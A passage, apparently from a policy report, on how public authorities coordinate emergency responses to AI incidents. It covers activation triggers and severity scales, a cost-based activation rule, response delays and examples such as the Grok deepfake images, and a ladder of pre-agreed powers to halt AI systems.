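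The car standards are also limited as evidence, because the agencies had months to negotiate. *The Joint-Decision Trap*, a 1988 paper by the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf, explains why such negotiations can go badly. It compares German federalism with the European Community and finds the same pattern in both. When a central decision needs the agreement of all or nearly all member governments, and the existing policy continues until they agree, any member that benefits from the existing policy can block a change. The changes that pass are often weak compromises. The members also have to agree to any reform of the voting rule, and those with a useful veto seldom give it up.

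The heatwave example has the same structure on a small scale. If the three officials fail to agree, the grid AI carries on and the depot stays without power. That outcome suits the energy regulator, which therefore gains by prolonging the discussion. One remedy is to change the default so that the depot gets its power back after twenty minutes unless the regulator gives a safety reason.

*Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), by the public administration scholar Martin Landau, challenged the assumption that overlap between agencies is always waste. Engineers put two braking circuits in a car because a system can be more reliable than any of its parts. If each authority independently misses a dangerous interaction 20% of the time, two authorities will both miss it only 4% of the time, and three will all miss it less than 1% of the time. Assigning each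 task to only one authority is efficient but leaves no protection if that authority makes a mistake.

Landau's argument also depends on the agencies being independent, and those in the welfare scenario are not, because they share data. People may also relax when they know someone else is watching. The political scientist Scott Sagan, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), argued that adding more guards at nuclear sites could reduce security for this reason, among others. Adding an authority also increases false alarms. If two authorities each wrongly raise an alarm on 5% of days, independently of each other, at least one of them does so on almost 10%.

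Overlap seems more useful for noticing trouble than for giving orders. The health authority loses little if the transport authority also watches ambulance delays, and it may learn something. But if both can command the traffic AI, one may open the side streets while the other closes them. For the heatwave city, the most sensible arrangement is probably to keep the authorities' mandates separate and add a small joint body with a named lead and deputy. Several authorities would watch the same connections, but only one would be responsible for each order. A single AI regulator might still be worthwhile for overseeing the companies that build the most capable models, because one body of expertise covers most of that problem.

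Scharpf's work suggests that the legislature should write the decision rule when it creates the body. If the members choose the rule, they have a strong reason to choose unanimity, and all of them would then have to agree to change it.

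## When to activate the joint body and when to stand it down

A named lead and deputy can help only once someone activates the joint body, which means moving it from routine to emergency work. Officials who activate it late lose time that the response needed, but if they activate it for every odd reading, they tire out the people involved, who may then be slow to respond to a real emergency.

### Four kinds of trigger

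Joint bodies generally rely on one or more of four triggers. The first is a measured threshold, such as an average ambulance delay of more than ten minutes. The second is a severity scale, which ties each level of incident to a level of response. The body activates when officials grade an incident at or above a certain level. The third trigger is a request from a member, and the fourth is a decision by the chair.

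All four can fail when an incident is serious in total but stays below every single authority's threshold, as in the heatwave.

| Trigger | How it fails in the heatwave | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Measured threshold | No protected customer has lost power, average journey times are on target, and crews are six minutes late against a limit of ten | A joint threshold that adds the measures together |
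| Severity level | Each authority grades its own part as minor, and the highest of three minor grades is still minor | Grading connected events as one incident |
| Request by a member | The health authority sees the harm but blames a busy evening; the energy regulator knows about the power cut but sees no harm | Letting members ask on suspicion, without proof |
| Decision by the chair | Staff tell the chair only about serious incidents, so the chair hears nothing | Sending the chair a regular list of minor oddities, sorted by district |

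The authorities could set a joint threshold by expressing each measure as a share of its own limit and adding the shares. Suppose power cuts to flexible customers stand at 70% of the level at which the energy regulator would investigate, traffic queues at 60% of the transport authority's limit and ambulance delays at 60% of the health authority's. None has reached its limit, but the shares add up to 190%, which would activate the cell if the joint threshold were 150%. Adding the shares is crude because it gives traffic queues the same weight as ambulance delays.

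The Obama administration's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) deals with the problem by defining a cyber incident, or a group of related ones, as "significant" if it is likely to cause demonstrable harm to national interests or to public health and safety. Ten related minor intrusions can therefore justify activation if they are likely to cause such harm together. But someone first has to recognise that the incidents are related, which the heatwave authorities have failed to do. The revised CISA form that Pogorelec describes would not help them, because it is for cyber incidents.

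### The US Cyber Incident Severity Schema

The US government grades cyber incidents on a six-level scale. The 2016 *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* presents it as a way for agencies to agree on how severe an incident is, how urgently to respond, how senior the coordinating officials should be and how much to invest. The definitions in the table paraphrase CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*. The last column follows CISA's draft *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024).

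| Level | Definition | Joint response |
|---|---|---|
| 5, Emergency (black) | Imminent threat to large-scale critical infrastructure, the stability of the national government or American lives | As for level 3 |
| 4, Severe (red) | Likely to do significant harm to public health or safety, security, the economy, foreign relations or civil liberties | As for level 3 |
| 3, High (orange) | Likely to do demonstrable harm to any of these, or to public confidence | The incident is "significant", and a coordination group may form |
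| 2, Medium (yellow) | May do such harm | The plan's decision points begin to apply |
| 1, Low (green) | Unlikely to do such harm | None under the plan |
| 0, Baseline (white) | Unconfirmed or inconsequential | None under the plan |

A coordination group can form from level 3 upwards, but reaching that level does not create one automatically. Under the 2016 directive, a group forms on the order of a National Security Council committee or the Cyber Response Group, a White House-led body of senior officials. It also forms if two or more of the agencies that usually attend the Cyber Response Group request it. A group must form when a significant incident hits infrastructure that the Secretary of Homeland Security has listed as able to cause catastrophic regional or national effects. The National Security Council activated the process after the SolarWinds breach, according to PubKGroup's *White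 House Activates Cyber Emergency Response Under Obama-Era Directive*.

The two-agency rule stops one worried agency from activating the joint body alone. It would not suit the heatwave, where only the health authority has much reason to request activation.

Under CISA's draft, the agencies in the Cyber Response Group set the severity level by consensus, and the National Security Council decides if they disagree. The agencies therefore need a joint decision before they can use a scale meant to speed up joint decisions. The UK's method is probably faster. According to the National Cyber Security Centre's *Categorising UK cyber incidents*, only the centre's incident team and its counterparts in law enforcement may grade a cyber incident.

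The US update is still unfinished, as far as public sources show. Comments on the draft closed on 14 February 2025, according to CISA's *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*. Matthews, in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, still described it as a draft in late 2026, so the 2016 plan still seems to be the official one.

The scale has a more basic weakness for activation decisions, which is that it mixes the likelihood of harm with its size. Level 2 covers incidents that may cause harm, and level 3 covers those that are likely to. An incident with a 5% chance of an enormous loss could therefore be rated level 2, where no group forms, even if its expected loss exceeds that of a likely but modest incident at level 3.

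To help grade incidents, CISA analysts also score each one in several categories and take a weighted average between 0 and 100, according to the Cyber Policy Portal, a database of national cyber policies. If the three authorities in the heatwave each scored their own part at 30, the average would also be 30, however badly the parts combined. Under the scheme, analysts do consider connected incidents when they assess a campaign, but a campaign normally has an attacker, and the heatwave has none.

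### The WHO's all-or-nothing alarm

The World Health Organization (WHO) has much more experience declaring emergencies that involve many authorities. Its Director-General can declare a Public Health Emergency of International Concern (PHEIC) after consulting an expert committee. *From PHEIC to PHECs* (Evaborhene, 2026) lists three conditions: the event is extraordinary, it endangers other countries through international spread, and it requires a coordinated international response. The Director-General makes the final decision, and in 2022 declared an emergency over mpox although the committee had not recommended one.

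For years the WHO had no formal step between declaring an emergency and not declaring one. In January 2020 it decided that COVID-19 did not qualify, and about a week later that it did. Critics, including the expert committee and the Director-General, called the system too restrictive and too simple. Some governments wanted a traffic-light system with a lower level of alert, which a review panel had proposed in 2015 after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. *To tier or not to tier* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) describes how negotiators dropped the lower level and added a higher one, the "pandemic emergency". The new level took effect on 19 September 2025, according to MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025).

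Zhang and Guo defend that outcome. They argue that the WHO already sends governments early warnings through bulletins and an information site, and that a formal lower alert would add bureaucracy without bringing in money or vaccines. Even a full declaration has often failed to bring in either. Governments seem to have responded more to the word "pandemic". A WHO review committee found that most countries substantially increased their response only after the Director-General used the word on 11 March 2020, 41 days after he had declared the emergency.

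The argument applies less well to a coordination cell. The WHO has to persuade governments to commit resources, whereas the members of a cell can put their own duty officers to work as soon as a lower level begins. But the argument suggests a useful way to test any intermediate level, by asking whether somebody has to do something different when it starts.

The mpox outbreaks also support letting a second authority trigger an emergency response on its own. The WHO ended its mpox emergency in 2023, while the disease was still spreading in Africa. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, which assesses threats to the continent, declared an emergency in August 2024. By then, 13 African Union states had reported 17,541 cases and 517 deaths. The WHO declared a new emergency later that month. Evaborhene considers it unclear whether the African declaration influenced the WHO, but the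 declaration started a response on the continent that did not depend on a global decision.

### Severity scores and phases for AI incidents

AI incidents have no established scale of this kind. The October 2026 US guidance leaves severity scores for future work, and the EU's AI Act grades incidents only roughly, through deadlines that vary by type of harm.

A proposal based on public health comes closer. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, sort types of AI incident into six phases:

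- No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded a case, perhaps only because nobody could detect one.
- Rare occurrence: cases appear now and then.
- Rapid expansion and unmitigated: cases grow faster than use of the technology, without effective controls.
- Endemic and unmitigated: cases settle at a persistently high level.
- Endemic and mitigated: cases continue, but controls have made them fewer and less severe.
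- Rare and mitigated: cases are few and mild, and the controls work.

Each phase comes with suggested measures, from early monitoring to compulsory reporting and audits. Panels of experts would decide the phase, because incident counts can rise when the technology becomes more dangerous, when more people use it, or when journalists become more interested in it. Abraham and colleagues tested the idea on autonomous vehicles because California requires companies to report collisions and miles driven. The public AI Incident Database had 75 autonomous vehicle incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, with an average reporting delay of 170 days. After comparing the database with California's records, the researchers concluded that statistical models could inform the experts but not replace them.

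Because these phases have a delay of 170 days, they cannot help officials who must decide within hours whether to activate a cell. They are more useful for choosing what a joint body should watch between emergencies, and they can help officials decide when to stand down.

### The activation rule

Officials can derive a rule for activation from three quantities. Let p be the probability that the emergency is real, C the cost of activating, and L the loss that activating would avoid if the emergency is real. The cost C arises either way. The expected saving is p × L, so activating is worthwhile when

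p × L > C, which is the same as p > C / L.

If activating the joint body costs $200,000 and would avoid a loss of $10 million, the threshold is a 0.2 / 10, or 2%, chance of an emergency. Officials should activate the body even when they are 97% sure that nothing is wrong, because 50 activations cost as much as one emergency that they failed to prevent.

L includes only the loss that the joint body can prevent. If an emergency would cost $40 million and the members could prevent a quarter of that, L is $10 million. L also shrinks over time. Once the members can prevent only $2 million of the loss, the threshold rises to 10%, so officials who wait for better evidence need to be more certain than at the start.

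This rule covers only the decision to bring people together. Switching off the traffic AI costs more, so that decision needs its own calculation. If a shutdown would cause $3 million of disruption but avoid a $10 million loss, officials would need to be at least 30% sure that the loss would otherwise occur.

Nobody can calculate the exact cost of late ambulances, but rough figures are often good enough. Even if activation cost twice as much as expected, the threshold in the example would rise only to 4%. The members can agree on the figures before an emergency, when they have time to debate them.

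### False alarms and the second alert

The rule requires an estimate of p, and people tend to overestimate it after an alarm. Suppose one in 200 of the disturbances the authorities monitor is a real emergency. One authority detects 90% of the real emergencies and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other cases. Out of 10,000 disturbances, 50 are real emergencies, and the authority detects 45 of them. It also raises about 498 false alarms among the other 9,950. The chance that an alarm signals a real emergency is therefore 45 in 543, or about 8%.

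Now suppose a second authority, with equally accurate and fully independent monitoring, raises the alarm about the same disturbance. Its monitoring would confirm about 41 of the 45 real cases but only about 25 of the 498 false alarms, so the chance that the emergency is real is now about 62%.

After the first alert, the chance of a real emergency is 8%, which is above the 2% threshold, so officials who have to decide at once should activate, although they will be wrong about eleven times out of twelve. If the second authority can check quickly, officials would do better to ask it first. If its monitoring shows nothing, the chance of a real emergency falls to about 0.9%, below the threshold.

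Over 10,000 disturbances, waiting for confirmation would save about $95 million in unnecessary activations but miss four or five more real emergencies, at a cost of about $45 million. Waiting also reduces the loss that activation can still prevent. On these figures, waiting is worthwhile as long as it reduces that avoidable loss by less than about 12%. If the avoidable loss falls steadily to zero over two and a half hours, as it might in the heatwave, officials have about 19 minutes to get an answer.

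The 62% figure holds only if the alerts are independent. If both authorities use monitoring software from the same vendor or running on the same AI model, one error may set off both alarms. The table assumes that the second system repeats the first system's result in some share of cases and produces an independent result in the rest.

| Share of cases in which the second system repeats the first | Chance that the emergency is real after two alerts |
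|---|---|
| None | 62% |
| 10% | 36% |
| 50% | 14% |
| All | 8% |

Even a small overlap in the false alarms of two authorities' systems makes the second alert considerably weaker evidence of a real problem. Shared software or a shared database can cause this overlap. The authorities could estimate it by checking how often their systems have raised false alarms together in the past. A phone call from a bus depot manager may be better evidence than another alarm from the same software.

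### Activating in steps

People who answer eleven false alarms for every real one may also begin to respond slowly or not at all, an easily overlooked problem known as alarm fatigue. Graded activation limits this fatigue because most false alarms then reach only a few people. Evaborhene recommends tiered activation for Africa's health emergency system too.

The lead should apply the activation rule to each step separately, comparing the step's extra cost with the extra loss it would avoid. Suppose a small cell of the lead and the authorities already involved costs $100,000 and would avoid $9 million of the $10 million loss. The probability threshold for activating it is about 1.1%. Calling in all the other members costs another $100,000 but avoids only $1 million more, so the lead should wait to do that until the probability is above 10%.

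| What officials know | Probability of a real emergency | Step |
|---|---|---|
| One alert; a second authority has checked and found nothing | 0.9% | Duty officers keep watching |
| One alert; nobody else can check in time | 8% | Small cell |
| Two alerts from systems that share half their results | 14% | All members |
| Two independent alerts | 62% | All members |

If a second authority can always check alerts in time, only about 65 of the 543 go beyond a couple of duty officers. But officials may settle for the small cell because it feels like a safe compromise. A time limit would help. After an hour, for example, the lead would have to call in the other members or stand the cell down.

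### Standing down

It is best to write the exit conditions when activating the joint body, because by the end its members have reasons to keep it going. None of them wants to be blamed for stopping too early, and the body may have brought them extra staff and attention.

The Obama administration's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) requires a cyber coordination group to dissolve once the remaining response no longer needs the powers or resources of more than one agency, or once agencies no longer need their special emergency procedures. In the heatwave, that point comes some time after the depots get their power back at seven, because the buses still have to charge and the side streets have to clear. The cell might reasonably close once ambulance crews in every district have arrived within their estimated times for a full hour. If one good reading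 were enough, the cell might close and reopen several times in an evening.

With an expiry date, the cell shuts down even if nobody acts to close it. When the US Secretary of Homeland Security declares a significant cyber incident to release recovery funds, the declaration expires after 120 days unless the Secretary renews it, according to CISA's draft. For a cell dealing with a city's AI systems, 24 hours seems more suitable.

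Expiry dates do little to end an emergency if renewal is easy. A US national emergency ends on its anniversary unless the President extends it, and in July 2016 the Obama administration extended one over Lebanon that had been declared in August 2007. The WHO's temporary recommendations lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them, yet the polio emergency declared in 2014 was still in force in early 2026. There may have been good reasons for both, particularly for polio, which still spreads. Renewal should at least require a written reason and the approval of someone outside the cell.

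Zhang and Guo distinguish two ways in which an international organisation's emergency powers can develop. Under a ratchet effect, exceptional powers become normal, as with the WHO's power to declare a pandemic emergency after COVID-19. Under a rollback effect, a backlash reduces them, as it did after the 2009 flu pandemic. The powers of a temporary joint body for AI could develop in either way. Officials who gained access to a city's traffic and ambulance logs for one hot week might still be collecting them three years later, although no legislature had voted for permanent monitoring. The joint body's special access to data should therefore end when the body is stood down. If similar emergencies keep happening, a permanent body may well be justified, but the legislature should create it openly, with a mandate and a budget.

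The cell also has to hand over any problems it has not fixed. If it closes at ten in the evening and another hot day is forecast, the depots could lose power again the next afternoon. The energy regulator would need to ask the grid operator whether the depots should still be on the list of flexible customers, and the health authority would need to have the dispatch software's estimates corrected. One named official should check that both have been done.

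The phases that Abraham and colleagues propose can help officials recognise when an emergency only appears to be over. In the "endemic and unmitigated" phase, incidents have stopped increasing but the harm continues at a high level. For example, if the cell stands down because ambulance delays have levelled off at six minutes, patients are still waiting six minutes too long.

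## Why incidents outrun scheduled review

A joint body that activates at the right moment can still act too late, because activation is only one of the delays between the first sign of trouble and a remedy. Delays in responding to an incident last minutes or days, and are a separate problem from the law lagging years behind AI. People often blame late responses on the lag in the law, but fixing either problem often does nothing for the other.

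### The pacing problem

Legal scholars call the law's lag behind technology the pacing problem. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, argues that technologies are developing ever faster while legislation, regulation and the courts are, if anything, slowing down. As a result, some problems fall under increasingly outdated rules, and others get no meaningful oversight.

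The Collingridge dilemma, from a 1980 book by David Collingridge, makes the gap harder to close. Policymakers can change a new technology fairly easily while its effects are uncertain, but by the time the effects are clear, the technology is entrenched and hard to change. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies this dilemma to AI policy.

Bengio and colleagues describe a rule that may already be going out of date. Some governments require stricter risk management for AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by using more computing power when it answers, so a model below the threshold may be more capable than the rule assumes.

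Public bodies face the same problem when their own staff adopt AI tools. Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026), in *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*, use the term "speed asymmetry" to describe how an employee can adopt an AI tool in minutes while a new governance instrument takes months or years. In 2023, for example, the UK Cabinet Office warned civil servants not to put sensitive data into generative AI tools that many of them were already using. The researchers drew the concept from a literature review and have not yet tested it with interviews or case studies.

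Even if the legislature had updated every rule on grid, traffic and dispatch software on the morning of the heatwave, the depots could still have lost power at 2.10 p.m. without anyone telling the health authority. But even the best duty officers could not correct a rule that covers the wrong models.

| Remedy | Rules that lag over years | Response that lags in one incident |
|---|---|---|
| Rules about results, such as late ambulances, instead of technical features | Helps: the rule can outlast a change in the technology | Little effect |
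| A fixed date for reviewing thresholds and definitions | Helps | No effect |
| Interim guidance while standards are unfinished | Helps companies comply sooner | Little effect |
| Duty officers and a standing call line | No effect | Shortens notifying and convening |
| Information gateways and common formats | No effect | Shortens sharing |
| Pre-agreed powers | May themselves take years to enact | Remove convening and deciding in defined cases |

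### The Grok images of January 2026

Both gaps appeared in an incident with Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to remove the clothes from photographs of real women and children. The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, of which at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or around 190 a minute according to The Independent.

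Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on Monday 5 January and gave it until Friday to explain itself (Ofcom, 2026). That Friday, X limited the feature to paying users. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and X added technical restrictions two days later.

Ofcom went from first contact to formal investigation in a week, which is quick for a regulator. But X had four days to reply, long enough for another 1.1 million images at 190 a minute. Many would have been outside Ofcom's remit, which covers only users in the UK.

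Before Ofcom could order X to stop, the Online Safety Act required it to gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and hear the company's response. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court for interim measures. Other authorities worked to their own timetables. Brazil's government and prosecutors gave xAI 30 days to prevent the spread of sexualised deepfakes, while Australia's regulator investigated under a scheme for image-based abuse, according to The Herald's *Elon Musk’s Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026). X added its restrictions before Ofcom had reached a provisional decision. Because many authorities and members of the public were objecting at once, it is hard to say whose pressure worked.

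The EU's legal response took much longer, though it was fast for legislation. The European Commission proposed a package of amendments to the AI Act on 19 November 2025, before the incident. Negotiators reached political agreement by 7 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). The package took effect on 27 July, 250 days after the proposal, going by the dates in ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). Its ban on AI systems that make such images has applied since 2 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. That was almost eleven months after Ofcom first contacted X.

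The ban should reduce argument among authorities next time over whether a product is legal, but it doesn't help them learn of the next outbreak any sooner. The package also shows that passing a law quickly doesn't end the pacing problem. It postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties because the standards and support measures that companies need were not ready, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* explains. For critical infrastructure, those duties will start about three and a half years after the EU adopted the act.

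### The response chain as a sum of delays

The other gap is easier to calculate. If each step in the response chain starts only when the previous one ends, the total delay is the sum of the steps. Suppose that in the heatwave, detecting takes 20 minutes, notifying 30, sharing 40, convening 60, deciding 60 and acting 30, or 240 minutes in all. If the harm starts at H₀ and doubles every d minutes, then after T minutes it has reached

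H(T) = H₀ × 2^(T/d).

If the harm doubles every 30 minutes, it doubles eight times in four hours, reaching 256 times its original size. The last two columns of the table show when each step would end if the chain began with the power cut or with the first late ambulance.

| Step | Minutes | Growth in harm by the end of the step | Start at 2.10 p.m. (power cut) | Start at 5.10 p.m. (first late crew) |
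|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 20 | 1.6-fold | 2.30 | 5.30 |
| Notify | 30 | 3.2-fold | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Share | 40 | 8-fold | 3.40 | 6.40 |
| Convene | 60 | 32-fold | 4.40 | 7.40 |
| Decide | 60 | 128-fold | 5.40 | 8.40 |
| Act | 30 | 256-fold | 6.10 | 9.10 |

Without the convening and deciding steps, the chain takes 120 minutes and the harm grows only 16-fold. Those steps matter only because they are long, and saving 30 minutes at any step halves the final harm, so officials should look for the half hour that is easiest to save. They can also overlap steps by convening while the facts are still coming in. The 40 minutes of sharing then add no time, and the harm grows about 102-fold instead of 256-fold.

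Removing the two steps has a much smaller effect when harm accumulates steadily. If two more patients wait too long every half hour, 16 have done so after four hours and eight after two, so removing the steps only halves the number.

Growth also reaches a ceiling. Starting from one patient, the formula gives 256 after four hours, but perhaps only 60 people in the affected districts call an ambulance that evening. A logistic curve describes growth that starts out almost doubling every half hour and slows as it approaches a limit:

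H(T) = 60 / (1 + 59 × 2^(−T/30)).

It gives about 49 patients harmed after four hours and 13 after two, so the shorter chain would spare roughly three-quarters of them, compared with 94% under unlimited doubling. With a ceiling of ten patients, the shorter chain would spare only about a third, because most of the harm would happen in the first two hours.

An unreliable chain allows more harm than its average length suggests. Suppose it takes 180 minutes half the time and 300 minutes the other half. The average is still 240 minutes, but if harm doubles every 30 minutes without limit, it grows 64-fold in the first case and 1,024-fold in the second. That averages 544-fold, compared with 256-fold for a chain that always takes 240 minutes. A joint body could therefore gain more from preventing its worst delays, such as a duty officer who cannot be reached, than from responding slightly faster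 on an ordinary evening.

When the chain starts matters most in the heatwave. If somebody starts it when the depots lose power, the shorter version ends at 4.10 p.m., twenty minutes before the first buses fail to leave, which may be enough time to charge some of them. If it starts with the first late ambulance, even the shorter version ends at 7.10 p.m., ten minutes after the depots were due to get their power back.

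### Measured times, from seconds to years

The step lengths above are invented, and measured times for joint responses to AI incidents are scarce. For attacks, Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026), in *Governing at Machine Speed*, rely on two times, 27 seconds and 22 seconds. They argue that a person cannot notice, evaluate and escalate an alert and then act that quickly. Both figures come from companies that sell security services, and both need some explanation.

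The 27-second figure is the fastest "breakout time" reported by CrowdStrike (2026), and it comes from a single criminal intruder. Breakout time is the time between an intruder entering a network and moving to other systems in it. The average in 2025 was 29 minutes, and in one intrusion data theft began within four minutes of entry. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi call the 27-second case AI-enabled. CrowdStrike credits AI with speeding up attacks in general, but gives no evidence in its announcement that this intruder used it.

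The 22-second figure comes from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Some criminal groups specialise in breaking in and then hand their access to a second group. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time from break-in to hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. It fell mainly because the groups cooperated better, and the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. The figure therefore measures how soon the second group could start work, and any damage may come much later.

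Hand-offs of this kind appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. In a separate summary, Mandiant writes more cautiously that a hand-off "sometimes" takes less than 30 seconds. Kutscher says Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

Vendors have a commercial reason to publicise alarming numbers, and they see only the intrusions they detect or that clients ask them to investigate. Still, a four-hour chain is too slow even for the 29-minute average, which is a better basis for planning than a record.

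Policy work is much slower. The US Financial Stability Oversight Council, for example, must meet at least once a quarter. If an incident is equally likely on any day, a quarterly committee's next meeting will be about six and a half weeks away on average, unless its chair calls a special meeting.

| Interval | Length | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in to hand-off, median in the cases that had one | 22 seconds | Kutscher; vendor |
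| Fastest breakout | 27 seconds | CrowdStrike; vendor |
| Average breakout in 2025 | 29 minutes | CrowdStrike; vendor |
| Response chain in the heatwave | 4 hours | Invented figures |
| First contact with X to formal investigation | 7 days | Ofcom |
| Intruder's entry to detection, median | 14 days | Kutscher; vendor |
| Average wait for a quarterly meeting | About 45 days | Arithmetic |
| Entry to detection, median for espionage | 122 days | Kutscher; vendor |
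| EU proposal to amended AI Act in force | 250 days | ComplexDiscovery |
| Adoption of the AI Act to its duties for critical infrastructure | About 3.5 years | Official dates |

The 40 minutes allowed for sharing in the heatwave may well be too short. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi cite a 2026 survey by the data security company Kiteworks and the Ponemon Institute, in which half of organisations could not produce a complete record of AI access within one business day.

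### Measuring governance lag

If authorities measured their own delays, they would know which step to shorten. In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, Liu (2026) proposes a way to do this for robots and other AI systems with physical bodies. The proposal is mainly about jobs, but two of its measures would suit a joint oversight body.

Reporting latency is the time before a deployment and its effects become reliably visible to the authorities. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's report arrived 83 days after the breach. Institutional response time runs from when the authorities have verified a signal until they change an enforceable duty, open a formal review, release funds for adjustment or deliver material support. Public statements and early consultations do not count, so Ofcom's response time in the X case would end with its formal investigation rather than its first contact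 with the company.

Liu also wants to measure coverage, the share of deployments that reports include. Without it, the time measures can mislead. An authority that hears about only one incident in ten could respond to each of those within two days and still leave nine in ten incidents without a response.

No measurements support the proposal yet. Liu recommends pilots as the next step and describes the trigger thresholds in a worked warehouse example as illustrative. Liu also warns that companies may game the indicators. Authorities could game them too. For example, a regulator judged on response time could open a formal review immediately and then not pursue it.

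For an emergency, the measure also stops too early, because opening a review does not end the harm. A coordination cell could instead record the time at the end of each of the six steps, and again when the harm has stopped. This takes almost no effort, and after a dozen activations the members would know whether they were losing more time finding people or reaching a decision.

### The governance inversion hypothesis

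A joint body adds a layer of governance, which might slow the response it is meant to speed up. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (Frimpong, 2026) makes this argument more generally about organisations that use AI, such as banks and hospitals. Under growing regulatory pressure, they may add committees, policies and audits while losing actual control of their systems. Authority spreads across departments, some of the new structures are symbolic, and more technical control passes to outside vendors. Officials may also hesitate to act because they fear liability or are unsure who is entitled to decide. The paper proposes that added complexity and layers of procedure make intervention slower and less coherent.

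If four departments in the response chain each take 15 minutes in turn to approve an order, they delay it by an hour, during which harm that doubles every half hour grows fourfold. The SolarWinds case also fits the hypothesis to some extent, since CISA ordered the software disconnected three days before the joint group was announced.

But Frimpong derives the hypothesis from older theories of organisations, not from data, and describes the propositions as exploratory and calls for empirical tests. The hypothesis is meant to apply most strongly where AI systems are complex, vendors control much of the technology and internal authority is weak. Testing it fairly would be difficult because governments tend to add rules where systems are already risky and complicated. Heavily regulated organisations might therefore respond slowly because of their systems rather than their committees. Comparing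 the same organisation's response times before and after it gained a new layer of oversight would be more convincing.

The delay a new layer adds also depends on whether anyone has to wait for it. A network of duty officers adds people and procedures but speeds up notification. A committee adds delay if it must approve each order, but not if it only receives a copy. Some delay serves a purpose. Salahuddin and colleagues list democratic accountability among the reasons public bodies are slow, because officials must be able to justify their decisions. Ofcom's rule that a company may respond before a final decision is a safeguard of this kind, and removing it would make mistakes harder to correct.

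### When speed matters less

Many harms from AI build up slowly, and a fast response chain achieves little against them. In the welfare scenario, a wrong risk score spreads between agencies over months. Liu describes warehouse robots that gradually take over parts of a job while the worker stays employed, so the change doesn't appear in employment statistics. A harm that doubles every 60 days grows by about 0.2% during a four-hour response chain, but by 87% if it goes unnoticed for 54 days, as the Medicare breach did. Regular audits and scheduled reviews are well suited to such harms if somebody looks at the right data.

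Acting too quickly can also cause harm. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in AI policy, where acting on limited evidence may lead to ineffective or harmful measures, while waiting may leave people unprotected. The same dilemma arises within a single incident. Officials who see only late ambulances and crowded side streets might order the traffic AI to send every car back to the main roads. If ambulances need those roads to reach the hospital, the order could delay them further.

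Whether a further check is worthwhile depends partly on how much harm a mistake would cause. Suppose the officials' first diagnosis has a 70% chance of being right, and checking for half an hour would raise that to 95%. The harm doubles every 30 minutes until officials take the correct action, which stops it. If they take the wrong action, they need an hour to discover and correct the mistake, and the harm quadruples in that time.

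| | Expected harm if they act at once | Expected harm if they check first |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong action only loses time | 1.9 times the present level | 2.3 times |
| A wrong action also doubles the harm | 3.1 times | 2.7 times |

On these figures, officials should act at once when a mistake would only waste time, but they should check first when a mistake would also make things worse. Sending extra ambulance crews to the two worst districts belongs in the first row, and rerouting all the city's traffic probably belongs in the second.

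Giving people less time to decide can make their decisions worse. *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Ali, 2026) cites earlier research in safety-critical fields suggesting that human oversight breaks down when operations move fast and a system's outputs are hard to interpret. Tired reviewers begin to approve whatever they are shown. If a joint body cuts its deciding step from 60 minutes to five, its members may still sign off, but with much less thought. Officials can take as long as they need if they settle the conditions for an automatic stop months in advance.

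## Powers agreed in advance for use before anyone can meet

Authorities that agree on emergency powers in advance have time to think, but they have to judge an emergency they haven't seen. How much they should settle beforehand depends on how fast the harm grows and how much damage stopping a system by mistake would do.

### A ladder of four powers

Pre-agreed powers differ mainly in how much human judgement they require at the time. An automatic stop requires none, because software halts an action as soon as a measurement passes a limit. A duty officer with a written playbook decides whether the playbook's conditions hold, and can then take only the actions listed there. A temporary order gives one authority more discretion, but lapses unless the joint body confirms it. For a full joint decision, the members agree only on the procedure in advance. The table shows how the four might look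 in the heatwave example, with invented limits.

| Power | Trigger | Scope | Time limit | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic stop | Charge at the bus depots falls below what the evening timetable needs | The grid AI may not cut power to those depots; its other work continues | 30 minutes, renewable once | Engineers check every activation the next day |
| Duty officer with a playbook | Ambulances run five minutes late in two districts where the traffic AI is rerouting vehicles | One listed action, such as closing named side streets to through traffic | 2 hours | The officer's written reasons go to the joint body the next morning |
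| Temporary order by one authority | Reasonable belief that waiting would cause serious harm | One operator's system, within the authority's mandate | 4 hours, unless the joint body confirms it | The joint body confirms, changes or ends the order |
| Full joint decision | Any case that the other powers do not cover | Several systems, within the members' combined mandates | An end date that the members set each time | Courts and parliament |

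The automatic stop is deliberately narrow. It keeps the depots supplied but leaves the grid AI running. The AI must cut supply to another flexible customer instead, or alert a person if no flexible customers are left.

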